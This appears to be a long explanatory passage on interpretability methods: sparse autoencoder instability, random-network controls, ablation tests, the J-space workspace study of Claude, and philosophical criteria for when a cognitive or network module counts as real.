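All these designs give each entry a single direction, which suits a feature that is either absent or present to some degree. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts do not work like this. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week form a loop, with the days in order. Colours, ages and temperatures also lie along curves or curved surfaces. Moving the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changes the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape appears to affect those predictions.

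A sparse autoencoder can represent such a loop in at least two ways. In the first, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a few entries act as axes, and their strengths together give the position of any day. The same small group of entries must rebuild every point on the curve. In the second, which they call tiling, each entry covers one stretch of the curve, perhaps a single day. Capture needs fewer entries in total, but tiling can work with fewer active at once. Both preserve the loop, and both allow many versions, because the axes can be rotated and the borders between tiles can be shifted. Different seeds may therefore give different dictionaries that are equally correct.

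Bhalla and colleagues tested how a sparse autoencoder's results changed with the number of its 512 dictionary entries that were active at once. They used artificial data in 128 dimensions, with each example combining four known curves. The autoencoder captured the curves best with about four entries active. With fewer, it broke each curve into pieces and used the same entries for unrelated curves. With many more, it spread each curve over redundant entries that no longer had a clear role. In real language models, they mostly found a mixture of axes and tiles.

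This is another reason single entries can be misleading. A researcher who finds an entry that fires on Tuesday and Wednesday might report a feature for the middle of the week, when the model represents the week as a loop and the tool happened to assign that stretch to one entry. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups of entries that tend to fire together or to exclude one another. In the artificial data, these groups matched the original curves. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less reliable when an entry responds to several concepts at once.

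Their account fits the results from the 96 runs well, because if several sets of axes are equally good, the same subspace should recur with different entries. But it cannot explain all of the instability. Many of the unstable entries in GPT-2 responded to fragments of spelling, and fragments like "Tor" and "Whit" have no obvious order that would place them on a curve. They might share a small subspace without forming a continuous shape, as the 20 features in the artificial plane do.

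### Making the results more consistent

Researchers have proposed several ways to get the same dictionary more often. Archetypal sparse autoencoders, which Thomas Fel and his colleagues developed for image models, restrict each entry by tying it to typical examples in the data, but Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions from them on text. Another method removes some of the freedom to rearrange entries by training them in a fixed order, so that the first few have to reconstruct the input as well as possible before later ones add detail.

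Researchers can also change how the tool measures error. Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to directions in which the activations vary little, since the ordinary loss might neglect them. This could make the entries more stable, but it made the reconstruction much worse.

They had more success with pooling. They collected entries from many runs, removed near-duplicates, built a new dictionary from the 16,384 entries that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and contained far fewer unstable entries. On a standard set of tests, it did slightly better on two measures and slightly worse on two others. This shows that a dictionary can be made more stable with little loss in reconstruction, although the method requires training several sparse autoencoders. During the brief training, some entries drifted towards directions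 that reappear less often, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction.

A researcher whose only aim is consistency can always achieve it by using the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every sparse autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed. An earlier study had matched entries between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think its success probably depended on the shared seed.

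## Testing whether a reported feature belongs to the network

An entry can recur in every run without being a feature of the network. Researchers more often trust an entry because it is readable, meaning that the passages where it fires have something obvious in common, such as references to economic development. Readability alone is weak evidence, because the input text is full of patterns that the network did not create, and an entry can pick up one of them even if the network never uses it.

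A dictionary has too many entries for people to check, so language models usually do it. A model reads passages where an entry fires and describes what they share. A model then gets this description and some passages with marked tokens, and judges whether the marks show where the entry fired. The readability score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

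### Readable entries in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this scoring on networks with random weights. They trained TopK sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion adjustable weights, and on three kinds of random network. The first replaced all the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread in each table of weights. The second kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output, and randomised everything else. The third was the original network before any training.

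They also needed a case in which readable entries should be impossible, so they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random input vector every time it occurred. Because "papers" then never had the same input vector twice, no entry could consistently correspond to it.

For each dictionary, they scored 100 entries chosen at random. They also measured how many different tokens each entry responded to, using the entropy

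H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the entry's total activation that falls on token i. An entry that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

| Network | Readability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Above chance | Rises in later layers |
| Random weights | Similar to trained, especially in larger models | Usually low, with no rise in later layers |
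| Trained weights, random inputs | Near chance | High |

In the largest model, the readability results for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest model, and a 2023 study of single-layer networks also found that trained ones scored clearly higher. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of random and trained networks similarly well. Training some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text did not change the pattern.

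Readability does not even show that a dictionary describes the activations well. Heap and colleagues trained some very small dictionaries with only four entries active at a time. These were much worse at rebuilding the activations, but their readability scores were about the same.

The language model's descriptions can also make an entry sound more sophisticated than it is. One entry from a random network fired on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

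Entropy separates trained networks from random ones, but high entropy alone is not a sign of learning, since the network with random inputs had it too. In the random networks, entries that fired on more kinds of token usually fitted their descriptions less well. Only the trained networks had entries that fired on many different tokens and still matched a description. One would expect this of an entry for a general idea, such as economic growth, although entropy measures an entry's abstractness only roughly.

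### What a random network passes on

The entries found in random networks are not necessarily artifacts. A random network still receives a distinct vector for each token, and random weights can rearrange this information without destroying it. Suppose the input x contains a few active features, with strengths z and directions D, so that x = Dz. If a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W, then

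Wx = (WD)z.

W changes the features' directions but not their strengths. For example, if W doubles the first neuron's activation, the three directions from the two-neuron network described earlier, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), become (2, 0), (−1, 0.87) and (−1, −0.87). The same features are active on the same tokens, so a sparse autoencoder could still find them.

This explanation is simplified, since real layers do more than multiply, but it fits an earlier finding that sparse autoencoders recovered considerably more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many of its concepts are rare, which makes them easy for a sparse autoencoder to pick out even before the network processes the text. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, is not necessarily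 rare.

Random layers may also create some of the sparsity that the tool finds. When Heap and colleagues passed structureless random numbers through a small random network, the output became almost as easy to describe with a few active entries as the output from structured data. The experiments do not show how much of the result comes from the input and how much from the random layers.

A feature that appears in a random network may still matter in a trained one. A trained model has to distinguish between words, and it may well do so using a direction for "papers" that would have existed without training. The random control shows only that the interpretable feature is not evidence of learning. To find out whether the network uses the feature, researchers have to change the activations.

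### Ablating and amplifying an entry

The usual causal test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on some text and record its activations, h, at one layer. Let d be the entry's direction, with length 1, and z its strength on a given token.
2. Ablate the entry by replacing h with h − zd, or amplify it by adding more of d.
3. Let the rest of the network run as usual and measure how its output changes.
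4. Repeat with other directions, changing the activations by the same amount.
5. Try the same changes on text where the entry should not matter.

Patil and colleagues stress that the researcher should subtract the entry from the original activations, as in step 2, and not from the autoencoder's reconstruction. Otherwise, errors in the reconstruction will also change the output.

Comparing the reported feature with random directions in step 4 tests whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. But the activations may vary very little in most random directions, and the network may barely use them. A stricter comparison uses other dictionary entries that fire about as often and as strongly as the feature.

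If the entry has a larger effect than these controls, its direction matters to the network's output, but the network may not use that direction as a unit. Suppose a layer has 768 neurons and the network gets one feature from the first neuron alone, which has an activation of 10 while the others are at zero. The autoencoder returns an entry at 45 degrees to that neuron's direction, like the merged entry for "elephant". Removing the component along the entry lowers the first neuron's activation from 10 to 5. Subtracting a vector of the same length in a random direction typically changes it by only about 0.26.

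The entry therefore has roughly 20 times the effect of a random direction, even though the network uses a different direction. To discover the mistake, a researcher would have to test neighbouring directions and find one that changes the answer more and has fewer side effects. She could also find separate directions for the first letter and for elephants, then remove each one on its own.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

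Even when an explanation of a small network is complete, other explanations can do equally well. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks trained on simple logical functions, which were small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. One kind of explanation was a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task by itself. The other was an algorithm, with its steps matched to activity inside the network. The researchers found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and several incompatible algorithms could pass the same causal tests.

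More than one group of units in a network can qualify as the circuit for a task. Suppose a network computes the same answer in two separate groups, and either group is enough. If a researcher silences everything except one of them, the network still gives the right answer, so either group would pass as the circuit. Silencing only one group at a time would suggest that neither matters, because the other would still produce the answer.

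Different algorithms can also explain the same behavior. Suppose a network should answer "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. It might check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. Or it might check whether only the first is on and whether only the second is on, and answer "yes" if either check succeeds. Both algorithms always give the same answers, so only the network's internal activity could distinguish them, and Méloux and colleagues showed that this activity may fit more than one algorithm.

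These networks were tiny, so we can't infer from the results how many explanations would survive testing in a large language model. A large model does many more tasks, which gives researchers more ways to rule explanations out, but it also has far more possible circuits. Whatever the network's size, passing a causal test supports an explanation only to the extent that rival explanations would have failed the same test.

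Causal tests can also miss an error because they test for something else. Researchers often want to know how a model changes when a company fine-tunes it, or trains it further, for instance to make it a chat assistant. One tool learns a single dictionary for both the original model and the fine-tuned one. Each entry has one strength but two directions, one for each model. If the direction for the original model shrinks to zero, the entry looks like something that fine-tuning added.

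In 2025 Julian Minder and colleagues showed that the sparsity penalty can produce such entries by mistake. Suppose an entry should contribute 1 to the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.3 to the original model's. If it contributes c to the original model, the loss from that contribution is

(0.3 − c)² + λc.

Without the penalty, the best value of c is 0.3. If λ is 0.8, the best value is zero, while the best contribution to the fine-tuned model is still 0.6. The entry then seems new, although both models have the feature. BatchTopK, which doesn't have this penalty, largely avoids the problem.

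Ablating this entry might well change the fine-tuned model's answers, so the entry could pass the usual causal test. That would be good evidence that the fine-tuned model uses the direction, but no evidence that fine-tuning created it. To test whether fine-tuning created it, a researcher has to look for the same feature in the original model using a method without this penalty.

### A stable effect from unstable entries

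Patil and colleagues argue that the effect of an ablation can be stable even if dictionary entries are not. They studied small networks that solve physics equations, each of which takes a position x and a time t and returns a quantity such as temperature. They trained three networks for each of six equations, and three sparse autoencoders for each network.

Dictionaries from different seeds had little in common. Their matched entries had an average cosine similarity of about 0.35, and about 1.5 per cent of pairs were above 0.7. But when the researchers ablated the entries that best matched physical quantities, the effects tended to be concentrated in small parts of the solution. On average, 80 per cent of an ablation's effect fell in about 32 per cent of the positions and times, compared with 59 per cent for principal component analysis, an older method that does not look for sparse entries.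 They conclude that this localisation belongs to the network and not to any particular dictionary.

The evidence does not support that conclusion well. The reported stability is between networks trained from different seeds, but the low similarity is between autoencoders trained on the same network. To show that the effect survives a change of dictionary, a test would need to ablate the best entry for a given quantity in each of the three dictionaries and compare the results.

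A more basic problem is that the localisation follows largely from the method. The researchers ablated entries in the last layer before the output, where the output is just a weighted sum of the activations. If W is the table of output weights, removing an entry changes the output by

Δu = z(Wd).

W and d are the same at every position and time, so the effect is large exactly where the entry's strength z is large. An entry that is active in a tenth of the positions and times can affect only that tenth. Sparse autoencoders, unlike principal component analysis, are designed to produce entries that are often inactive, so a difference between them is unsurprising.

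The comparison with matched entries is more informative because they come from the same dictionary as the chosen entries and have about the same average strength. By the paper's definition of the measure, the matched entries were more localised than the chosen ones for four of the six equations, yet the paper counts those four as successes.

Another result shows why these networks need a random control. The closest match between an entry and a physical quantity, a correlation of 0.951, came from a network whose solution had an error of about 95 per cent. The quantity was x − 30t, which describes how a wave moves in that equation, and Patil and colleagues infer that the network had learned this structure even though it failed to solve the equation. But if x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, x − 30t has a correlation of −0.998 with t. An entry that tracked only time would match nearly as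 well, and because the network receives time as an input, an untrained network might contain such an entry too.

### Language units in language models

Some researchers look for components larger than single entries. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the language localizer from Fedorenko's group to 18 language models and selected the small share of units that responded most selectively to sentences over non-words. Silencing these units severely impaired the models on language tasks, but silencing random units did not.

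Silencing the selected units goes further than a brain scan because it tests whether the models need them. But random units are a weak comparison. If the selected units also have unusually large activations, silencing them could damage anything the model does. A better comparison would be units that are just as active but respond equally to sentences and non-words.

It is also difficult to show that the units serve only language, because a language model receives every task as text. A model that can no longer understand an arithmetic problem will fail it even if it can still calculate. The best evidence would be a double dissociation, with a second set of units whose loss impairs calculation but spares language. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units that specialise in reasoning and in understanding other people's minds. They found them in some models but not in others, so the division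 seen in one model may not hold for others.

The localizer also needs a random control. Sentences and non-words contain different tokens, so some units in an untrained network will respond more to sentences just because of the input. Finding such units in a trained model is therefore not a sign of specialisation, and the case for language units depends on the ablations.

### The J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, proposes a component that serves many tasks and compares it to the global workspace that some neuroscientists believe the brain has. In that theory, specialised processors do most of the brain's work separately, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace that all of them can read.

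To look for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, the researchers developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It calculates how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would alter the model's final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. It then averages the results over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Combining J with the weights that turn the final layer into word scores gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at some point. The J-space is the set of all activations that combine a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

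In one test, Claude was asked to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

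Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has. If the direction for "spider" had worked only because it already contained some of the answer, "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether directions outside the J-space would work as well. They found the direction for each concept by averaging activations, without using the J-lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. They then swapped one part at a time. In the first test in the table, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. In the second, it had to answer questions with an unstated step, like the one about the spider.

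| Test | Swap inside the J-space | Swap outside the J-space |
|---|---|---|
| New item among the model's top five answers | 59% | 5% |
| New answer is the model's first choice | 61% | 28% |

The part of each concept's direction inside the J-space had the larger effect, even though it was only a small fraction of that direction. When the researchers held the relevant J-space directions at their normal values, the effect of the outside part fell from 28 per cent to 6 per cent, so most of that effect had passed through the J-space at a later layer.

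The method itself produces some of this difference. The J-lens picks directions that change which words the model outputs, so what remains after removing them should affect those words less. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results about naming things less surprising. The same concern applies, less strongly, to questions with an unstated step, because the answer is still a word. The best comparison would use directions that affect the final layer just as strongly but do not correspond to any word.

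This explanation works less well when the same swap affects some tasks and not others. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, Claude said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

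This suggests that naming a language and writing in it depend on partly different information. However, this is only a single dissociation, and continuing the passage may be harder to disrupt. The researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the model could still draw on the Spanish words before the question. The evidence for two separate processes would be stronger if a change outside the J-space spoiled the Spanish but left the model able to name the language.

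The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. The heaviest version of this removal reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated step almost to zero, but barely affected simple classification. In another experiment, removing J-space directions made Claude's descriptions of its own experience much more mechanical, while other changes of the same size to the activations had little effect. The effect therefore depended on which directions the researchers removed, not just on how much they changed the activations.

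### Whether the J-space is one component

The J-space seems to act as a workspace only in the middle layers, from a little over a third of the way through the model until shortly before the end. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this could be an artifact, because the J-lens might fail to detect similar information in earlier layers.

They therefore ran a test that did not depend on the lens. They replaced a country's name with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture. From about the layer where the workspace seemed to begin, the activations switched sharply from one country to the other. Something in the model does change at that depth, but the switch doesn't necessarily mean that a workspace begins there.

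The boundaries of the J-space are less certain. Gurnee and colleagues call the limit on the number of active directions somewhat arbitrary. The vocabulary also has more tokens than the activations have dimensions, so the same activation can be described by many combinations of J-lens directions. Allowing only a few active directions narrows the possible descriptions, as it does for sparse autoencoders, but does not guarantee a unique one. The lens also has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write.

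Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper, and their responses appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One commentator, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, says he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another company. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but he thinks the J-space only approximates it and the J-lens is not a canonical way to reach it. He expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and report others that are not there, and he doubts that every detail in the paper will hold for other models.

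A successful replication makes it unlikely that the main effects are specific to Claude. But Nanda also used the J-lens, so the replication does not rule out an error that the lens would make in any model. Finding the same intermediate results with a method that does not rely on the vocabulary would be a better check.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, see many parallels between the brain's workspace and the J-space, but also important differences. They expect the brain's workspace to have its own kind of cells, with long connections, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents. Silencing units one at a time would therefore be unlikely to reveal the J-space. The brain also sustains its workspace through loops of activity, which are largely absent from these models.

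Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, question in the same collection whether the J-space is a single component. Some parts of the model copy J-space directions from one token to another more strongly, on average, than they copy other directions. But Butlin and colleagues point out that the average would also be high if each part copied only a fragment of the J-space. The model would then have several smaller channels that the J-lens groups together because their contents can all be put into words.

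## What would count as a module being real

Whether the J-space is one component or several depends on what counts as a component. The same question arises for the face area, the store for spoken words and the entries in a dictionary. Researchers often agree on the data in these cases but disagree about whether the part exists. Sceptics point out that different methods find different modules, while defenders cite modules that several methods have found.

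### The argument from method dependence

The sceptical argument is short:

1. The modules that researchers find vary with the method they use.
2. What is real does not vary with the method.
3. So the modules are not real.

Plenty of evidence supports the first premise. A new threshold changes the borders of a brain region, a new resolution changes the number of clusters, and a new seed changes many dictionary entries. The second premise is true if it means that looking at something differently doesn't change whether it exists. But the conclusion follows only if every method would detect everything real, which is false.

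A map of one county may show every farm, while a map of the whole country shows only cities and motorways. The farms left off the national map are still real. The two maps are compatible, since someone with enough county maps could work out what the national map should show. The different counts of parts in Simon's building were compatible in the same way.

Changing coordinates, by contrast, replaces every number without adding or removing detail. Suppose a ship is 3 km east and 4 km north of a harbour. If the axes turn anticlockwise by 45 degrees, its coordinates become 4.95 and 0.71. Its distance from the harbour is still 5 km, because 3² + 4² and 4.95² + 0.71² both come to 25. The distance is a fact about the ship and the harbour, whereas the split into 3 and 4 also depends on the axes. The rotated factors of intelligence research are like those coordinates, and so are dictionary entries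 that change with the random seed while the space they cover stays much the same.

Sometimes a further fact favours one set of axes. If a current carries a ship north-east, only one coordinate changes as the ship drifts, provided one axis runs along the current. A sailor could discover this by watching the ship move, but not from its position at one moment. Ablation can likewise favour one set of axes in a network, if removing one combination of units stops one task and spares another.

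Disagreement between methods counts against a module being real when both methods should detect it and only one does. If one detailed map shows a church on a hill and another, equally detailed and from the same year, shows bare grass, at least one map is wrong. It also counts against a module if the result depends on a setting that has nothing to do with the system, such as the number of groups a researcher tells a program to find.

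In psychology, a method can also change what it measures. Feest (2022) points out in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter* that experiments work only because people react to them, but people also react in ways the researcher did not intend. Someone trying to remember digits might repeat them silently, picture them or notice a familiar date. Two memory tests can give different results because people did different things, and both results may be correct.

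### What makes a result an artifact

The philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen found no standard definition of an artifact in the philosophy of science, so they wrote one. *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, describes its two parts. The first is causal and requires that something disrupt the chain of causes that should connect the thing under study to the data. The second is pragmatic, because the right chain depends on what the researcher wants to know.

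Their example is a sonogram, an image made with sound waves, in which kidney stones appear as sparkles. An anatomist would call the sparkles an artifact because the kidney contains no sparkles, but a medical researcher would call them a result because they show that something is scattering the sound.

Once a researcher has chosen her question, whether the data can answer it is a matter of fact, not opinion. The dictionary entry that misses "elephant" is an artifact if she wants to know what the network represents, but a good result if she wants to know how the sparsity penalty behaves.

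On Feest's account, artifacts are conclusions that researchers draw from their data because they wrongly believe the experiment worked as planned. They assume that they manipulated and measured what they meant to, and that nothing else interfered. For example, a patient in a short-term memory test might fail to repeat digits because he cannot hear them properly or has trouble speaking. His low score would then be a poor reason to infer a damaged memory store, even if the researcher recorded every answer correctly.

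This account suits modules well because the measurements are often accurate and the mistake is in what people infer from them. Plaut's damaged networks, for example, really did show opposite difficulties, but a pair of modules inferred from those difficulties would be an artifact.

### The argument from convergence

The philosopher William Wimsatt called something robust if several independent methods can detect it, and treated robustness as a sign that it is real. James Bogen and James Woodward drew a related distinction in 1988 between data, which depend on the details of one experiment, and phenomena, which should be "detectable by means of a variety of different procedures". The reasoning is that independent methods have different faults, so they are unlikely to produce the same error.

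Suppose that a method reports a module 80 per cent of the time when there is one and 20 per cent of the time when there isn't. A single report then multiplies the odds that the module exists by 4, and three independent reports multiply them by 4³, or 64. But suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the three methods share a flaw that makes them all report a module regardless. In that case,

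Pr(three reports | module) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.561

Pr(three reports | no module) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.107.

The three reports now multiply the odds by only about 5. Adding more methods with the same possible flaw could never raise this figure above 10, because the flaw alone would make them all agree one time in ten.

For some years, biologists believed that bacteria contained a small structure called the mesosome, which they could see under the electron microscope. As Feest recounts, their way of preparing the cells had created it. Every laboratory that prepared its samples the same way could confirm the finding, so these confirmations were weak evidence that the mesosome was real.

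Methods for finding modules can share flaws too. Much of the evidence for a short-term store comes from short-list tests given to patients, healthy volunteers doing two tasks at once, or volunteers in a scanner. These tests also require other abilities, such as keeping items in order, which could affect all the results. Researchers also tend to sort their materials into words and locations beforehand, which makes it hard to discover a store that divides things differently. And some methods, such as clustering programs, divide data into parts even if there are none to find, so two of them may agree only because they divide uniform data in similar places.

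The same caution applies to neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends trying several designs of sparse autoencoder, because a finding that holds across them is stronger evidence. This is sensible, but the original design and TopK can both merge "elephant" and "starts with E" into one feature, so comparing them would not reveal that error.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) distinguishes a strong claim, that all models must converge on the same basic features, from a weak one, that models develop similar features when their tasks, data and designs are similar. If two language models trained on much the same text share a feature, either claim could explain it.

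Some evidence for the short-term store has different weaknesses from the rest. In the 1960s, the psychologist R. Conrad found that people trying to recall letters often replaced them with similar-sounding ones, even when they had seen the letters rather than heard them. This suggests that people hold the letters as sounds, and the inference does not depend on the effects of brain damage. But the finding comes from a test with lists, so it is only partly independent of the other evidence.

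### Is the short-term verbal store real?

Convergence is a reason to believe in a module, but it doesn't explain what would make the module real. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several criteria, which can lead to different conclusions about the same case. The short-term store is a useful test because it involves two claims: that people have a part whose loss reduces immediate memory for spoken words and largely spares other kinds of memory, and that this part is a store. Patients such as K.F. and J.B. are evidence for the first claim, but Buchsbaum and D'Esposito question the second because they think the damaged area links hearing to speech.

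The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1983 that scientists have good reason to believe that something exists when they can use it to investigate something else. His example was physicists who sprayed electrons onto a metal ball to change its charge while looking for quarks. Woodward gives a more exact test, in which X causes Y if changing X would change Y, provided that the intervention does not affect Y by some other route.

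Psychologists use what they know about the short-term store to study other mental abilities, much as Hacking's physicists used electrons to study other things. They have people repeat a word aloud, which should interfere with silent rehearsal, and see which other tasks suffer. In a 1996 study by Trevor Robbins and colleagues, repeating a word had little effect on how well chess players chose moves, but a spatial task made their choices worse.

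However, people can manipulate something successfully while being wrong about what it is. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out limits on steam engines while thinking of heat as a fluid. Engineers could move heat around, but the fluid did not exist. Repeating a word might likewise occupy a link between hearing and speech rather than a store. It might also distract people, in which case it would fail Woodward's test. Interventions therefore support the first claim better than the second.

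In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett argues that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete list. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. One pattern of cells, called a glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after 100 steps it will be 25 cells further along if it meets nothing on the way. Gliders aren't part of the rules, but anyone who knows about them can predict the grid with far less work than by applying the rules to every cell.

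Suppose 100 patients each take 20 memory tests, for a total of 2,000 scores. If two abilities per patient and two weights per test are enough to reproduce the scores closely, 240 numbers can replace the 2,000. One of the abilities might be the capacity of the short-term store, which would make the store a real pattern by Dennett's criterion. But a rotated pair of abilities would also need 240 numbers. Dennett accepts that different patterns in the same data can both be real, so his criterion doesn't determine whether the part is a store or a link if both predict the same scores.

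Richard Boyd instead looked for properties that some mechanism keeps together. Animals of one species, for example, share many traits because they interbreed and have common ancestors. Fodor made a similar claim when he called modules a natural kind, a category that exists in nature and not just in our classifications.

Butterfill's complaint about lists of properties applies here too. Without an explanation of why the properties occur together, it is hard to tell when two theories are about the same thing. Elizabeth Spelke's "core knowledge" systems, for instance, are domain-specific and encapsulated. Researchers have variously presented them as an alternative to Fodor's modules, an addition to them, or another version of them, and Butterfill sees no way to choose among these views except by stipulation.

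His own explanation is that modules compute in a narrow sense, in which each step depends only on the representations involved, not on whatever else the person believes. Ordinary reasoning does depend on other beliefs. Sarah's absence from a conference may be good evidence that she is ill, until you learn that she has an urgent paper to finish. A process that could not use such facts would be encapsulated, so the explanation covers at least encapsulation, the most important of Fodor's marks. This explanation depends on Fodor's disputed argument that ordinary thinking does not work by such computation.

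The properties of the short-term store have a more detailed explanation. People can hold only a few words, lose them within seconds unless they rehearse, confuse words that sound alike, and remember fewer long words than short ones. Alan Baddeley's theory is that the words are held as fading sounds, which silent speech refreshes. Long words take longer to say, so more of them fade before the person can repeat them. This is the kind of mechanism Boyd's criterion requires, but it is hard to decide where the mechanism ends. If silent speech produces most of these effects, they may be properties of the speech system as a whole.

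Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl faced a similar problem with psychological tests in 1955. No single behaviour defines anxiety, so they proposed judging a test of anxiety by whether its results fit a network of predictions about other tests, behaviour and circumstances. A test whose results fit has construct validity, and the case for the construct is stronger when the successful predictions are more varied.

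The short-term store has passed one demanding test of this kind. In 1988 Baddeley and colleagues studied P.V., an Italian woman who could repeat very few spoken words. If the store helps people learn unfamiliar sounds, she should have trouble with a new language. She learned pairs of Italian words normally but learned almost none of the Russian words she heard paired with Italian ones. The theory therefore explained something beyond the short span that had led psychologists to propose the store. Still, a damaged link between hearing and speech might also make new words hard to learn, so a successful prediction like this one does not single out the store as the explanation.

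The least demanding criterion is usefulness. In *Massive Modularity*, Villena (2023) suggests treating massive modularity as a way of generating hypotheses, not as a claim about what exists. He thinks the data do not settle the claim and the theoretical arguments for it are inadequate. One argument is that people cannot search everything they know in time to act, so the mind must consist of encapsulated modules. But a process can save time by stopping as soon as it has found enough, even if it can draw on any information. The argument then supports only modules in Carruthers's looser sense.

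An idea can be useful without being true. Sailors have long navigated by treating the stars as if they were fixed to a rotating sphere. Likewise, the idea of a short-term store helps a speech therapist explain why a patient forgets telephone numbers and suggest writing them down, but this does not show that the store is real. *Experimental Artifacts and Scientific Realism*, an abstract for a talk at WashU, argues that scientists who try to avoid artifacts want contact with reality, not only a theory that fits the data. A drawing of a mesosome fitted what biologists saw under the microscope, but the mesosome was an artifact.

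The verdicts on the two claims compare as follows:

| Criterion | There is a separate part | The part is a store |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Supported | Undecided |
| Compression | Yes | Yes, but a link may do equally well |
| Property cluster | Supported | Depends on where the mechanism ends |
| Construct validity | Supported | Undecided |
| Usefulness | Yes | Yes, for some purposes |

Only an experiment for which the two theories predict different results could decide between a store and a link between hearing and speech. For example, patients could be asked to repeat meaningless speech while they are still hearing it, which requires the link but very little storage. If a patient could do this normally but could not repeat three digits after hearing them, a damaged link would be hard to accept as the explanation.

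### Levels of analysis

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that the debate over massive modularity rests on a misunderstanding. They distinguish three levels of describing the mind. At the intentional level, we describe a person who sees, believes and decides; at the functional level, only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs by rules; and at the implementational level, cells and chemicals. We can likewise describe vanilla ice cream by its taste, its molecules or its particles, and leaving out the taste does not make a drawing of the vanillin molecule incomplete.

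On Pietraszewski and Wertz's reading, Fodor's modules are whatever a central "I" cannot reach, so his notion makes sense only at the intentional level. Evolutionary psychologists use "module" for a mechanism with a function. There is no "I" at the functional level, so the claim that the mind consists entirely of modules does not leave one out. Pietraszewski and Wertz conclude that the two sides have been talking past each other, and they recommend dropping the word "module" and stating the level of analysis.

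Their reading of Fodor is open to doubt. A calculator program that cannot open the computer's address book is encapsulated, and we can describe that without referring to an "I". Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, notes that some passages in Fodor support a functional reading, but his main objection is that many people on both sides instead use "module" to mean a domain-specific mechanism. Cosmides and Tooby, for example, proposed modules for recognising faces, using tools and caring for children. Critics who reply that some mechanisms handle many kinds of information disagree with them about the same question.

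Pietraszewski and Wertz also say that massive modularity, properly understood, follows from Darwin's theory. Egeland answers that this is true only if "module" means any evolved mechanism, and that domain specificity does not follow. He illustrates this with a simplified form of the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average value of a trait:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is its fitness (roughly how many offspring it leaves), and bars mark averages. The trait's average rises if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The equation doesn't determine whether a mechanism that evolves this way will handle one kind of information or many, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

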